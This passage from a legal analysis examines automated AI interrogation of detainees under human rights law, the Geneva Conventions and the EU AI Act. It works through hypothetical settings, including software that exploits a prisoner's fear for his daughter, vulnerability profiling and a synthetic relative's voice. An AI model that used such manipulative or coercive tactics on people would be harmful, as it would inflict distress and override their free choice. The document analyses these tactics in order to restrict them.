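Setting B, as described, is also lawful under these tests. The man may feel foolish or hurt when he realises that the friendliness was a technique, but ordinary disappointment falls well below the European Court's minimum level of severity. The answer could be different if the software spent months becoming an isolated man's only confidant and then used his trust against him. That would be the betrayal of rapport that Melzer describes, and would be closer to setting C.

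In setting C, a few remarks about the prisoner's daughter would probably not be ill-treatment, though they might breach Article 17. Weeks of such remarks, timed to follow his refusals and continued despite visible distress, probably would be. They would cause fear and anguish capable of breaking his resistance, which is close to how the European Court described degrading treatment in 1978. The defence could reply that *Gäfgen* involved an explicit threat of pain, whereas this software never threatens anyone. This difference would be a serious obstacle to a finding of torture. A court would probably want evidence of very severe suffering, such as a breakdown or suicidal thoughts, and proof that the people in charge knew about it and continued. The American torture statute would be even harder to satisfy without an implied threat to the daughter or a profound disruption of the prisoner's personality.

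Setting D is almost certainly ill-treatment if the guards isolate the prisoner and disrupt his sleep for more than a short time. Whether it is torture depends on details the description leaves open. Two nights of poor sleep and a cheerful synthetic message from home would probably not be torture. Three weeks of isolation, erratic sleep and a relative's voice begging him to talk very likely would be, even without hooding or wall-standing. If the voice makes him believe that someone is about to kill or severely hurt his relative, it could also meet the American requirement of a threat to another person, though prosecutors would still have to prove prolonged mental harm. The threat can cause that harm even if nobody has touched his family, because he cannot find out that the voice is fake.

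## Silence, privacy of thought and the use of statements in court

An interrogator can respect the bans on coercion and ill-treatment and still obtain a statement that a court should not use. Suppose the prisoner in setting B mentions, in one of his friendly conversations with the machine, that he was there when his unit shot two men who had surrendered. He is now a suspect as well as a source of intelligence. If his captors try him for a war crime, he has rights that mattered little when the questions were about his unit's positions.

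### The right not to testify against oneself

Article 14 of the 1966 Covenant gives anyone facing a criminal charge the right "not to be compelled to testify against himself or to confess guilt". In General Comment 32 (2007), the Human Rights Committee interprets this as prohibiting "undue psychological pressure" as well as physical pressure, whether direct or indirect.

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights does not mention a right to silence, but the European Court of Human Rights treats it as part of the fair trial that the article guarantees. In *Allan v. the United Kingdom* (2002), the Court repeated that the right protects an accused person from improper compulsion and helps to prevent miscarriages of justice. To decide whether a state has destroyed the essence of the right, the Court considers how much compulsion the authorities used, what safeguards the person had,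 and what the authorities did with the material they obtained.

The wartime rules also prohibit forced confessions. Article 99 of the Third Geneva Convention prohibits "moral or physical coercion" to make a prisoner of war admit guilt of the act of which he is accused. Article 75(4) of Additional Protocol I says, in nearly the same words as the Covenant, that nobody may be compelled to testify against himself or confess guilt, and Protocol II repeats this for civil wars. States can suspend parts of the human rights guarantees in an emergency, but the wartime rules have no clause allowing this. Article 99 adds to Article 17's general ban on coercion because wilfully depriving a prisoner of war of a fair trial is a grave breach of the Convention, while coercion alone is not.

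All these rules concern criminal proceedings, and it can be hard to tell when an intelligence interview has become a criminal investigation. In many countries, a police officer who hears a witness incriminate himself must stop and warn him that he need not continue. Intelligence software would probably ask for more detail, because its success is measured by whether the prisoner talks. Unless its developers have trained it to recognise a confession, it may not warn the prisoner until he has confessed in full.

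### An informer in the cell

*Allan* is the closest precedent for a machine that elicits statements without threats. Police in Manchester suspected Richard Allan of shooting a supermarket manager in 1995. On his solicitor's advice, he refused to answer their questions. The police bugged his cell and the visiting area, and put a long-standing informer, known in the judgment as H., in the cell with him. They told H. to "push him for what you can". H. later claimed that Allan had admitted being at the scene. No recording contained this admission, and no evidence other than Allan's alleged admissions connected him with the killing. A jury convicted him by ten votes to two.

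The European Court unanimously found that using H.'s evidence had violated Article 6. It held that the right to silence protects a suspect's freedom to choose whether to speak to the police, so it is not limited to cases of duress. The authorities undermine that choice if they use subterfuge to get what the suspect refused to tell them and then rely on it at trial. Nobody had directly coerced Allan, but the Court thought psychological pressure had made his disclosures less than voluntary. He was in custody on suspicion of murder, the police were pressing him in interviews, and after weeks of sharing a cell with H. he was likely to confide in him.

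Following Canadian cases, the Court asked whether the informer acted for the state and whether he elicited the statement. An automated interrogator plainly meets both tests, since the army runs it and its purpose is questioning. The Court's description of the pressure on Allan also fits a prisoner who spends weeks talking to sympathetic-sounding software. The comparison is closer if a hostile officer questions the prisoner each morning and the software takes over in the evening, because Allan alleged that the police had used a day of interviews to "rattle" him so that he would talk more freely to H.

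The analogy is weaker on deception. Allan complained that the police had disguised an interrogation as a conversation between prisoners, although the British government argued that he at least suspected he was being recorded. The man in settings A to C knows that his questioner works for his captors. If he has refused to talk and the software keeps trying to persuade him, his situation is closer to *Singh*, where Canada's Supreme Court accepted such persistence. A court could therefore distinguish *Allan* in setting B, provided the captors had warned him of his rights once they suspected him. Setting C is harder, because he knows who is questioning him but may not know that the software brings up his daughter whenever he resists. No court appears to have decided whether hiding the method is as bad as hiding who the questioner works for. The Human Rights Committee's phrase "undue psychological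 pressure" is a better basis than deception for excluding what he says in C.

Setting D fits the Canadian precedent best. In *Broyles* (1991), police sent a detained man's friend to visit him with a hidden recorder. The friend exploited the man's trust to undermine his lawyer's advice to stay silent, and the Supreme Court of Canada held that the trial court should not have admitted the resulting evidence. Imitating a relative with a synthetic voice exploits the same kind of trust, and unlike the friend, the relative has not agreed to take part.

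An army could also recreate the situation in *Allan* without a formal interrogation, by giving prisoners a chatbot for company and secretly reading what they tell it. Merely listening might be lawful. In *Liew* (1999), the Canadian court accepted a statement to an undercover officer because the suspect had started the conversation and the officer had not steered it towards a sensitive subject. But chatbots often ask follow-up questions, and a prisoner's answer to such a question would be much harder to call spontaneous.

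Software may produce better evidence than H. did, because it can keep a complete transcript. H. was a professional criminal awaiting sentence, and the key admission rested on his word. A transcript would prove what the prisoner said, though not that it was true. A judge who knew of the false-memory experiments would also want to see whether the software had praised the prisoner for accepting details it had supplied.

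### Whether a pulse can be testimony

A prisoner who stays silent may still react to what he hears. Courts usually hold that the privilege against self-incrimination covers testimony but not physical evidence such as blood. Sensors that infer mental states from the body are hard to classify because they use physical measurements to find out what someone knows.

The Supreme Court of India's *Selvi v. State of Karnataka*, decided in May 2010, is the leading case on this problem. Investigators had tested people without their consent, using polygraphs, a brain test that looks for signs that someone recognises details of a crime, and questioning under sodium pentothal, a drug that lowers inhibitions. The government argued that the tests did no bodily harm and were a milder alternative to police violence. A lower court had reasoned that polygraphs and brain tests could not compel testimony because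 they required no spoken answers.

The Supreme Court disagreed. It compared the tests to a nod or a pointed finger, which can convey what a person knows without words. Unlike blood and hair samples, which reveal facts about the body, the tests give the examiner knowledge from the person's mind that investigators could not otherwise obtain. The judges concluded that the results were "personal testimony" and that compelling them violated the privilege. They also observed that legal advice becomes useless in such a test, because a lawyer's advice to say nothing does not help the client control his pulse.

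This reasoning applies well to a camera that tracks a silent prisoner's pulse while software reads out the names of villages. The test is meant to reveal which village he recognises, and the answer could incriminate him if someone committed a massacre there. The Indian court reasoned that a test can force a person to convey knowledge without any willed act, which answers the objection that the prisoner has not been compelled to do anything. The court's answer is persuasive, since an interrogator could otherwise avoid the privilege by using a less noticeable instrument.

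European judges might not go as far. In *Saunders* (1996), the European Court said that the privilege does not cover material "independent of the will of the suspect", such as breath, blood and urine. Read literally, that would leave an involuntary pulse unprotected. However, the prisoner's reaction to a village's name exists only because his captors provoked it, whereas the alcohol in a blood sample is there whether or not anyone asks a question. This difference favours the Indian view, but the *Saunders* judges were not considering lie detectors.

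The privilege is harder to apply to fear than to recognition. The Indian judgment quotes the legal scholars Ronald Allen and Kristin Mace, who think the privilege protects the "substantive results of cognition" but not simple responses such as fear and hunger. On this theory, it would protect the prisoner's recognition of a village but not his fear for his daughter. The system in setting C could then build much of its vulnerability profile without infringing the privilege. The prisoner's lawyer would have to challenge the captors' use of the profile to make him talk, and any incriminating statements that followed.

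The Indian court recognised that the privilege would not protect someone whom the state never meant to prosecute. It therefore relied separately on the constitutional right to personal liberty and held that nobody may be forced to take the tests, "whether in the context of investigation in criminal cases or otherwise". This second ground is more useful to an intelligence detainee. The judges also rejected the argument that an emergency, such as a hidden bomb, could justify the tests. They doubted that the tests would help in an emergency, because preparing them and interpreting the results takes considerable time. The judgment binds only Indian authorities, but any court facing the same question can draw on its reasoning.

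### Freedom of thought

Freedom of thought applies whether or not a person faces a criminal charge. Article 18 of the Covenant protects it absolutely, so a state cannot limit it even in an emergency. *Interim report of the Special Rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief* (Shaheed, 2021) was the first attempt within the UN system to set out comprehensively what the right covers. Shaheed proposed that it includes freedom from having to reveal one's thoughts, from being punished for them, and from having others impermissibly alter them. He also suggested that states should create conditions in which people can think freely.

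Shaheed says that the freedom not to reveal one's thoughts arguably includes a right to silence. But this freedom is absolute, so if it covered every memory, a court could never order a witness to describe a car accident. The European Court has treated such orders as limits on freedom of expression, which states may restrict for good reason. The absolute right must therefore cover only some thoughts, which makes it an incomplete protection against mind-reading, and little case law defines which thoughts it covers. Shaheed found that the Human Rights Committee had considered freedom of thought in at most one case where a claimant alleged a violation, and that the European Court had similarly avoided the subject.

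His discussion of punishment is easier to apply to automated interrogation. He argues that a state can violate the right by punishing someone for thoughts it has inferred, even if the inference is wrong. If guards take away a prisoner's exercise time because the software classified him as still hating his captors, they have punished him for a thought, and the software's accuracy is no defence.

Shaheed lists four factors that an assessor might consider when judging manipulation: consent, concealment, unequal power and harm. The Covenant's drafters did not want to prohibit moral or intellectual persuasion, so an honest argument that the war is lost would be acceptable. Setting C does badly on all four. The prisoner has not consented, he does not know why his daughter keeps coming up, his captors control his life, and the conversations distress him. In setting B, consent and power are much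 the same, but there is less concealment and little apparent harm. These factors come largely from legal scholarship rather than rulings, so a lawyer could use them to build an argument, but a court might not accept it.

Ligthart, Dore-Horgan and Meynen (2025), in *The Right to Mental Privacy*, suggest giving the absolute right to freedom of thought a workable scope by requiring a minimum level of severity, as the law on ill-treatment does. Serious intrusions into the mind would violate freedom of thought whatever their purpose, while lesser ones would fall under privacy or freedom of expression, where a state can sometimes justify them. Severity would depend on how much control the method leaves to the person, how important it is to him to keep the information private, the context, and his vulnerability. They exclude the state's purpose because weighing it would bring back the balancing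 that an absolute right is supposed to prevent.

Their chapter concerns brain scans of convicted offenders, but its factors can also be applied to prisoners of war. A prisoner keeps some control in conversation, since he can lie or say nothing. He has much less control over a camera that reads his pulse, perhaps less than over a brain scan, which usually needs some cooperation. The information in a vulnerability profile is intimate, and a prisoner is vulnerable to the people who hold it. On these factors, setting C has a fair chance of crossing the threshold, and adding sensors would strengthen the case. Ligthart and his co-authors regard the role of vulnerability as an open question.

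### Privacy as a limit on profiling

The ordinary right to privacy gives weaker protection but is easier to enforce. Article 17 of the Covenant prohibits arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy. Article 8 of the European Convention requires any interference to have a basis in law and to be necessary for a legitimate aim, such as national security. Ligthart and colleagues explain that collecting personal data can interfere with privacy even before anyone uses the data.

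An army would therefore need a legal rule that authorises the profile. In *Allan*, Britain accepted that it had violated Article 8 because no statute then regulated the police's hidden recorders. A general power to question prisoners might cover notes of what they say, but probably not software that infers their fears from their hesitations. The army would also have to justify how long it keeps the profile and who sees it. It may have a reason to record that a prisoner commanded a mortar team, but it seems to have little reason to keep a file on his anxieties after he has gone home.

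The right to privacy will seldom prohibit profiling outright. Courts have accepted secret surveillance and compulsory DNA tests to prevent crime, and gathering military intelligence is at least as important an aim. For setting C, the more promising argument is that the interference is disproportionate, because the captors could ask about the guns without recording what frightens the prisoner.

### The case for new mental rights

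Some scholars think these established rights are too general. In 2017, the ethicists Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno proposed new human rights to address neurotechnology, including a right to mental privacy. Shaheed reports broad agreement among experts that current legal frameworks are not ready for technologies that predict or read thoughts. A new right would give courts a specific text to apply, and detainees would not have to build a claim from several older rights.

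The legal scholar Ligthart (2022), in *Analysing brains and minds from neurotechnology to new human rights*, argues that established rights already cover these technologies if courts interpret those rights reasonably and specify what they require. Christoph Bublitz, another legal scholar, challenges supporters of a new right to explain why the privacy of the mind differs in principle from the privacy of the bedroom. He argues that the same general right protects both.

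Ligthart's argument is the better one in the case of interrogation. The prisoner in setting C wears no electrodes, and the software draws inferences about him from his words, so a right that protected only brain data would not cover this. Creating a new right might also encourage governments to claim that the conduct had been lawful until then. But Ligthart's approach depends on somebody specifying the rules, because courts have hardly applied freedom of thought and it gives an officer little guidance on what he may do. Shaheed recommends that UN bodies clarify the right, for example in a general comment, which would address that problem without requiring states to agree on a new one.

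### When a court must exclude a statement

Article 15 of the Convention against Torture forbids states to use a statement as evidence in any proceedings if it "is established to have been made as a result of torture". The only exception is a case against an alleged torturer, where the statement may be used as evidence that it was made. Article 15 mentions only torture, but the Committee against Torture also applies it to lesser ill-treatment. The Human Rights Committee says that courts may not use statements obtained by any treatment that violates Article 7 of the Covenant.

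Evidence that investigators find because of a statement is more contentious. In *Gäfgen*, the German trial court excluded everything the suspect had told investigators under the continuing influence of the police threat, but admitted physical evidence that his statements had led police to, including the boy's body. He then confessed again at his trial. The European Court held by eleven votes to six that the trial had been fair because the conviction rested on the new confession. The six dissenting judges wanted a rule excluding all evidence obtained by breaching the ban on ill-treatment.

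| How the authorities obtained the statement | Use of the statement | Use of physical evidence found through it |
|---|---|---|
| Torture | Makes the trial unfair | Makes the trial unfair |
| Inhuman treatment | Makes the trial unfair | Makes the trial unfair if it affected the verdict or sentence |
| Subterfuge that defeats a choice to stay silent | Depends on the circumstances, as in *Allan* | No fixed rule |

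If weeks of questioning in setting C amounted to inhuman treatment, a court following the European Court cases in the table would have to exclude the prisoner's account of the shooting. It might still admit the bodies if his account had led investigators to the grave. The dissenters had a good point about incentives, because an interrogator who expects to keep the physical evidence has less reason to worry about losing the confession.

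The burden of proof can decide the case. General Comment 32 requires the state to prove that the accused spoke of his own free will. English law, as the *Allan* judgment records, excludes a confession, even a true one, unless the prosecution proves beyond reasonable doubt that it was not obtained by oppression or by words or conduct likely to make it unreliable. An army that deleted its interrogation logs would struggle to meet such a standard. The Third Convention also requires a captor to try prisoners of war in the same courts and by the same procedure as its own soldiers, so the captor cannot adopt looser rules of evidence for them.

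### Questioning that never leads to a trial

Excluding statements from court deters only interrogators who want a conviction. Most military interrogators want information such as the location of enemy guns, and their forces will have attacked the guns long before a judge could rule on the transcript. Ordering an artillery strike is not a "proceeding" under Article 15. In *A v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2005), Britain's highest court held that courts could not admit statements obtained by torture, but several of its judges accepted that the authorities could act on such information to protect the public.

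*Allan* has the same limitation, because the Court objected to the use of the informer's evidence at trial. If the police had used it only to find the murder weapon and had never prosecuted anyone, Allan could still have complained of a breach of privacy but would have had no unfair trial to challenge. An uncharged prisoner of war is in much the same position, so the bans on coercion and ill-treatment matter far more to him than the rules of evidence.

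Captors who later decide to prosecute sometimes start again with new interrogators. Federal agents questioned Abd al-Rahim al-Nashiri at Guantánamo Bay in 2007, after about four years in CIA custody. Prosecutors wanted to use those statements in his trial over the bombing of the warship USS *Cole*, but a military judge excluded them in 2023 because his torture in CIA custody had tainted them.

Software could make it easier for a captor to fake a fresh start in questioning. The captor might assign the prisoner a new automated interrogator with a different name and a gentler manner, but give it the previous system's profile of his vulnerabilities. The prisoner would think he was speaking to someone new, while the system would already have data on which subjects had made him give in before. A court asked to admit the second statement should therefore find out what data the new system received,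 as well as how it behaved.

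## What AI laws cover and whether a new treaty is needed

The bans on coercion and torture apply to captors' treatment of a detainee whatever tools they use, while laws on artificial intelligence regulate the tool itself. The most detailed of these laws is the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which bans some uses of AI and imposes duties on others that it classes as high-risk. Two of its bans nearly describe setting C. They do not protect the prisoner of war in that setting, because the Act excludes military uses, but they could protect a criminal suspect whom European police questioned with the same software.

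### The ban on manipulative systems

*Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, from the law firm Mishcon de Reya's online edition of the Act, reproduces Article 5(1)(a), which bans selling, supplying or using an AI system if four conditions are met. The system must use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". Their aim or effect must be to materially distort someone's behaviour by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". That person must then make a decision they would not otherwise have made. This must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or someone else.

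Suppose police in an EU state use the setting C software on a murder suspect, and it brings up his daughter whenever he stops answering. If the police or the developers chose this tactic, it is purposefully manipulative. If the software learned it from earlier interviews, it is less clear whether the tactic counts as purposefully manipulative. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reads the ban as applying even when nobody intended to manipulate, and the words "or the effect" support that reading. The word "purposefully" suggests that intent is required, though it could describe how a technique works rather than what anyone intended. The European Commission has issued guidelines on the bans, but *Prohibited practices*, from Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes that they are not binding and that each case needs its own assessment.

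The second element resembles the ICRC's test for coercion, which is whether a method impairs a prisoner's free will. But the AI Act's ban also requires significant harm, so it is narrower than the ban in Article 17 of the Third Geneva Convention.

Harm is probably the hardest element to apply to police questioning. Weeks of deliberate distress would probably qualify, as would a false confession that sent the suspect to prison. If the confession was true, the police could argue that the Act was not meant to protect people from a correct conviction. That seems right about the prison sentence, but the suspect could still rely on the distress the software caused him. The Act does not apply to a captured soldier, but if it did, he could show harm more easily. The ban counts harm to other people, and a prisoner who gives away his unit's position may get his comrades killed.

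### The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerabilities. The ban again requires significant harm, but it does not require deception or a hidden technique, so it can cover an appeal that the suspect fully understands. However, as Perez-Sales summarises it, the vulnerability must come from age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation.

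A father's fear for his daughter is a vulnerability in the ordinary sense, but it comes from none of these unless detention counts as a social situation. Recital 29 of the Act says the situation must be likely to make people more vulnerable to exploitation, and its examples are extreme poverty and belonging to an ethnic or religious minority. Custody makes people easier to exploit, but these examples are longer-lasting disadvantages, and a court could decide that a week in a cell is different. A suspect who is 16 or has a learning disability would have a much stronger claim, provided the software exploited that weakness. A healthy adult's lawyer would do better to rely on the ban on manipulation.

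### Lie detectors and emotion recognition in policing

The EU AI Act does not ban AI lie detectors. Annex III, as reprinted by Mishcon de Reya, lists systems that police use as "polygraphs or similar tools" as high-risk. The list applies only where EU or national law permits such tools, so it does not authorise police to use them.

The European Commission's *AI Act*, a summary of the law, lists emotion recognition as a banned practice in workplaces and education and as a high-risk one elsewhere. An employer therefore may not use software to check whether a receptionist is anxious, except for medical or safety reasons, but the police may use it on a suspect if national law allows. This difference is odd, because a false reading can harm a suspect far more than a receptionist, and the European Commission's own *Law Enforcement* guidance says that police uses of AI involve "a significant degree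 of power imbalance". Legislators may have thought that the police had better reasons for using the technology, but those reasons look weak given how poorly it performs outside the laboratory.

Some interrogation software would fall outside both categories. The Act defines emotion recognition as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or voice. A program that infers from a man's typed answers that he is afraid for his daughter uses no biometric data, so the core of setting C is not covered. The definition would cover the program if it also analysed the tremor in his voice.

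The distinction between lie detectors and other interview software is also slight. In its guidance, the European Commission gives an example that it places outside the polygraph category: software that transcribes police interviews and flags changes in tone or pace without assessing whether a statement is true. The Commission adds that police should check whether such software amounts to emotion recognition. An officer who sees a flag can easily conclude that the person is lying, even though the software makes no such assessment.

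### Duties in force in December 2026

The bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerabilities have applied since 2 February 2025. A company that breaches them can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each member state decides to what extent its own public authorities can be fined.

The high-risk duties, which include risk management, automatic logs and human oversight, do not apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, lists 2 December 2027 as the start date for the rules on Annex III systems, which were originally due in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, attributes the implementation difficulties to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. Until December 2027, a police force whose national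 law permits AI lie detectors can use one without meeting the Act's duties on logs and oversight, although data protection law and criminal procedure rules still bind it.

Since August 2026, the EU AI Act has required developers to design AI systems so that people know they are talking to a machine. The Act exempts systems that the law authorises for investigating crimes, subject to safeguards. It therefore does not guarantee even a European suspect the disclosure that the prisoner receives in setting A.

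The 2026 amendments also added a ban, which took effect this month, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Police who shamed a suspect with a fake sexual image of him would breach the ban. The fake relative's voice in setting D would not, though it could count as a deceptive technique under Article 5(1)(a). EU legislators did not add interrogation when they amended the list of banned practices.

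### The exclusion of military and national-security uses

Under Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, the Act does not apply to AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whoever operates them. The exclusion therefore covers a private contractor questioning prisoners for an army as well as the army itself. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24* explains that public international law is "the more appropriate legal framework" for military AI. For a prisoner of war, that framework includes the Geneva Conventions.

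The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion. If an army lent its interrogation software to the police for a murder inquiry, even temporarily, the Act would cover that use.

National security is harder to separate from police work. In a December 2024 post on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law blog, Vogiatzoglou wrote that national security is hard to tell from public security in practice, and raised the possibility that a future court ruling would narrow the exclusion. If an intelligence officer and a detective take turns using the same system on a terrorism suspect, the government will call it national security, and the suspect's lawyer will call it a criminal investigation. The suspect has the better case, since a system that also serves a prosecution is not being used exclusively for national security.

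### The Council of Europe convention and the UN resolutions

In 2024, the Council of Europe, the 46-member body that drafted the European Convention on Human Rights, opened for signature a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Perez-Sales describes it as the first binding international treaty in the field. It requires parties to keep public authorities' use of AI consistent with human rights, to assess risks and to provide remedies. It also requires each party to consider whether some uses call for a ban, but does not list any banned practices itself.

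The convention has separate exclusions for national security and national defence. Under Article 3, a party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, on the understanding that those activities still comply with international law, including human rights law. Matters of national defence are excluded altogether, with no similar reference to international law. An intelligence service that used setting C on a terrorism suspect might therefore escape the convention's own duties, though the security exclusion refers to the service's existing duties under international law. An army that used the system on a prisoner of war would fall under the defence exclusion. Only states that have ratified the convention can owe duties under it, but even universal ratification would not help the prisoner, because the defence exclusion would remain.

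UN General Assembly resolution 79/239, of 24 December 2024, affirms that international law, including humanitarian and human rights law, applies to military AI throughout a system's life. The Assembly returned to the subject in resolution 80/58 on 1 December 2025. Neither resolution is binding, but the mention of human rights law gives detainees some support against governments that say humanitarian law displaces human rights law in war.

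None of these laws and resolutions appears to mention interrogation. The AI Act comes closest, with its entry on polygraphs.

### One system, three users

The police of an EU state, that state's army on an operation abroad, and a non-European army could each use the software in setting C, and their transcripts might be identical.

| User | EU AI Act | Other main limits | Where the detainee could complain |
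|---|---|---|---|
| Police in an EU state | Bans apply now, high-risk duties from December 2027 | Criminal procedure, European Convention, Convention against Torture | National courts, AI regulator, European Court of Human Rights |
| The same state's army abroad | Excluded | Third Geneva Convention, European Convention, Convention against Torture | National courts, European Court of Human Rights |
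| A non-European army | Excluded | Third Geneva Convention and the human rights treaties its state has ratified | Depends on the state |

The AI Act thus protects a murder suspect but not a captured soldier who has committed no crime. Article 17 of the Third Geneva Convention makes this less unfair, because it protects the soldier without requiring him to prove significant harm. But he lacks the Act's procedural safeguards. Nobody has to register or test the system before an army uses it, or keep its logs for a regulator, though some states must review new means of warfare for legality.

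The two armies differ mainly in who can judge them. A prisoner of the European army may be able to take his case to the European Court of Human Rights, which held in *Hassan* (2014) that a man whom British troops had captured in Iraq was within Britain's jurisdiction. The other army's prisoners may have no international court that can hear their cases.

According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, the EU AI Act applies to companies anywhere in the world that place AI on the EU market. A Texan company would have to comply when selling an interrogation system to French police, but not when selling it to the US Army.

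### McAllister's proposed protocol

Perez-Sales sorts the debate over law and coercive technology into three positions. Some lawyers would interpret existing rights more precisely, some would add new ones, and some would rethink how human rights law understands harm. He considers the positions complementary.

The most developed proposal for new treaty law on AI interrogation is an additional protocol to the Convention against Torture, which McAllister proposed in 2017 when she was a law student. She was thinking of robots that could hurt people physically as well as talk to them.

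The main gap she sees is that the Convention's definition of torture requires both a guilty purpose and an act, but when a robot is used, the human has the purpose and the robot performs the act. She thinks public attitudes to robots could make this worse. If courts hold that a robot cannot intend anything, there may appear to be no torturer. If people come to believe that robots do have intentions, officials can blame a "rogue" machine. She also expects governments to exploit any unclear wording, as US government lawyers did after 2001 when they argued that an interrogator who knew he would cause severe pain was not a torturer unless pain was his precise objective.

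Her protocol would ban torture and ill-treatment carried out through autonomous devices. It would define torture by conduct rather than intention. It would also declare that using robots in interrogation can foreseeably lead to violations for which humans are liable. She takes the idea of foreseeability from cases on wartime sexual violence, where judges have treated conditions such as displacement and forced conscription as signs that such violence was likely. The protocol would also cover the use of a robot's mere presence as a threat, since a detainee may think that only a human could show him mercy. The drafters would need to understand the technology, and states would have to meet again as it advanced.

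She restated the case in the 2025 article that UNDEF reposted, writing as Amanda McAllister Novak. By then her concern had moved from robots that injure people to chatbots that abuse them psychologically. She saw an even greater need for bans and criminal penalties, and questioned whether armies should have AI questioning systems at all. She also worried that hackers could turn a military system against the people it questions, and that contractors could set performance targets that reward bullying. The worry about targets applies directly to software that measures success by how much a prisoner talks.

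### Whether the existing ban is enough

One argument for interpreting existing law is that the Convention against Torture's definition begins with "any act" and does not specify an instrument. States did not need a protocol on field telephones to classify electric shocks delivered with them as torture. Article 1 also covers officials who instigate suffering or acquiesce in it. McAllister's survey of war-crimes cases includes rulings that accepted knowing risk-taking as intention, so the split she fears may be narrower than she suggests.

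McAllister argues that the Convention is not sufficient, because it failed to restrain human interrogators and so nobody should rely on it to restrain those who use robots. But the American programme after 2001 disobeyed a ban that plainly covered it, and a government willing to misread one treaty can misread a new protocol or decline to join it. The Convention's existing Optional Protocol, which set up a system of prison inspections, has far fewer parties than the Convention, and the United States has never joined.

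A new treaty could also do harm. If states agreed to ban torture by machine, a government that did not join could argue that the ban was needed only because such torture had been lawful before. The drafters could reduce this risk by stating that the treaty only confirms existing law, but they could not remove it, because a defence lawyer would still ask why the treaty was needed.

The 1995 protocol banning blinding laser weapons is a decent precedent for McAllister's side. The law of war already prohibited weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, yet states still thought a specific ban was worthwhile and agreed on it before armies had used such lasers widely. But lawyers disagreed about whether those lasers were legal, whereas nobody seriously argues that a state may torture a prisoner as long as software does it. The disagreement over automated interrogation concerns milder pressure, such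 as a few remarks about a prisoner's daughter, and a protocol banning torture by machine would not resolve it.

If the definition of torture did not require intention, a developer whose translation software malfunctioned and terrified a prisoner could become a torturer. The EU's new ban on intimate images suggests a better way to use foreseeability. The amending regulation covers systems intended to make such images, and also systems that lack adequate safeguards and for which the images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome". A similar rule could forbid supplying an interrogation system that predictably torments people, without calling every careless supplier a torturer. The EU could adopt this rule for police systems by amending Article 5 again. States would need a treaty or national laws to cover armies.

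The most radical position is that the problem lies in human rights law's basic approach to violations, rather than in a missing clause. Perez-Sales cites the legal scholar Teo, who argued in 2022 that human rights law focuses on separate, visible violations with an identifiable cause, while the harms of AI build up slowly and spread across many actors. Perez-Sales likens this to his earlier idea of a "torturing environment", in which suffering comes from a prisoner's conditions as a whole. His recommendations are more cautious. He wants UN bodies to interpret the present bans as covering cumulative harm caused through technology, and he suggests reading the AI Act's bans alongside human rights standards.

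Teo's criticism is strong for a border database that quietly downgrades thousands of travellers, none of whom can say who harmed them or when. It is weaker for a prison camp, because courts already consider the combined effect of small pressures when they judge ill-treatment, and the prisoner in setting C knows who is holding him, however many companies helped to build the software.

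## The responsibility of states, commanders, operators and developers

Perez-Sales lists the operator, the ministry, the vendor, the data broker, the systems integrator and the platform as parties that could be responsible when an automated interrogator harms someone. He expects that deciding which of them is responsible will often be harder than deciding how badly the victim suffered. Article 12 of the Third Geneva Convention answers part of this question for prisoners of war by making the detaining power responsible for their treatment, whichever soldiers captured them.

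A state's responsibility is separate from anyone's criminal guilt. A state can owe a prisoner reparation even if nobody who worked for it committed a crime, and imprisoning a guard does not settle what the state owes.

### Attribution to the state

International law has rules of attribution that determine whose conduct counts as a state's own, because a state acts through people. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set them out in 2001, and courts rely on them although they are not a treaty. A state is responsible for the conduct of its organs, including its army and intelligence services, and of people and companies that its law empowers to exercise governmental authority, such as a contractor with a statutory power to question prisoners. It is also responsible for the conduct of anyone who acts on its instructions or under its direction or control.

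The International Court of Justice interprets control narrowly. In *Nicaragua* (1986), the Court found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the Contra rebels, but it did not hold the United States responsible for all their abuses, because there was no proof that the country had effective control over the operations in which they committed them. In a prisoner-of-war camp, a captor could rarely avoid responsibility by paying a company to run the interrogator, because soldiers bring the prisoner to the room and take him back afterwards. The Third Convention also requires a commissioned officer of the regular armed forces to be in charge of every camp.

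Software is neither a state organ nor a person. Gaeta's *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?* examines theories that would treat what an intelligent weapon does as the weapon's own act. Such a theory is unnecessary for an interrogation, because officials decide to put the prisoner in front of the system and keep him there. Those decisions are acts of the state, regardless of what the software outputs.

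States already answer for agents whose behaviour they cannot predict. Under the Commission's rules, an official's conduct counts as the state's even if he exceeds his authority or disobeys instructions. If a state is responsible for an interrogator who ignores orders and torments a prisoner, it can hardly avoid responsibility for software that departs from its specification by pleading that nobody could have predicted this.

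The closest thing to an excuse is force majeure, an irresistible force or unforeseen event that makes it materially impossible for a state to comply with its obligations. A state cannot rely on force majeure if it assumed the risk, and an army that buys a system that composes its own questions has assumed the risk that some will be unlawful. Compliance was also possible, since the army could have used a human interrogator or asked no questions.

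The government's better argument is that torture requires intention, so the state has not tortured anyone if none of its officials intended severe suffering. That may be right, but the treatment would usually still violate the Third Geneva Convention. Article 17 bans unpleasant treatment of prisoners of war for refusing to answer, and Article 13 requires that they be treated humanely. Both can be breached without anyone intending severe suffering.

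A state cannot use its contract with the vendor as a defence against a prisoner's claim, though an indemnity clause might let the army recover its costs from the vendor. For grave breaches, Article 131 of the Third Geneva Convention bars states from releasing themselves or each other from liability, for example in a peace treaty.

### Duties to prevent, investigate and prosecute

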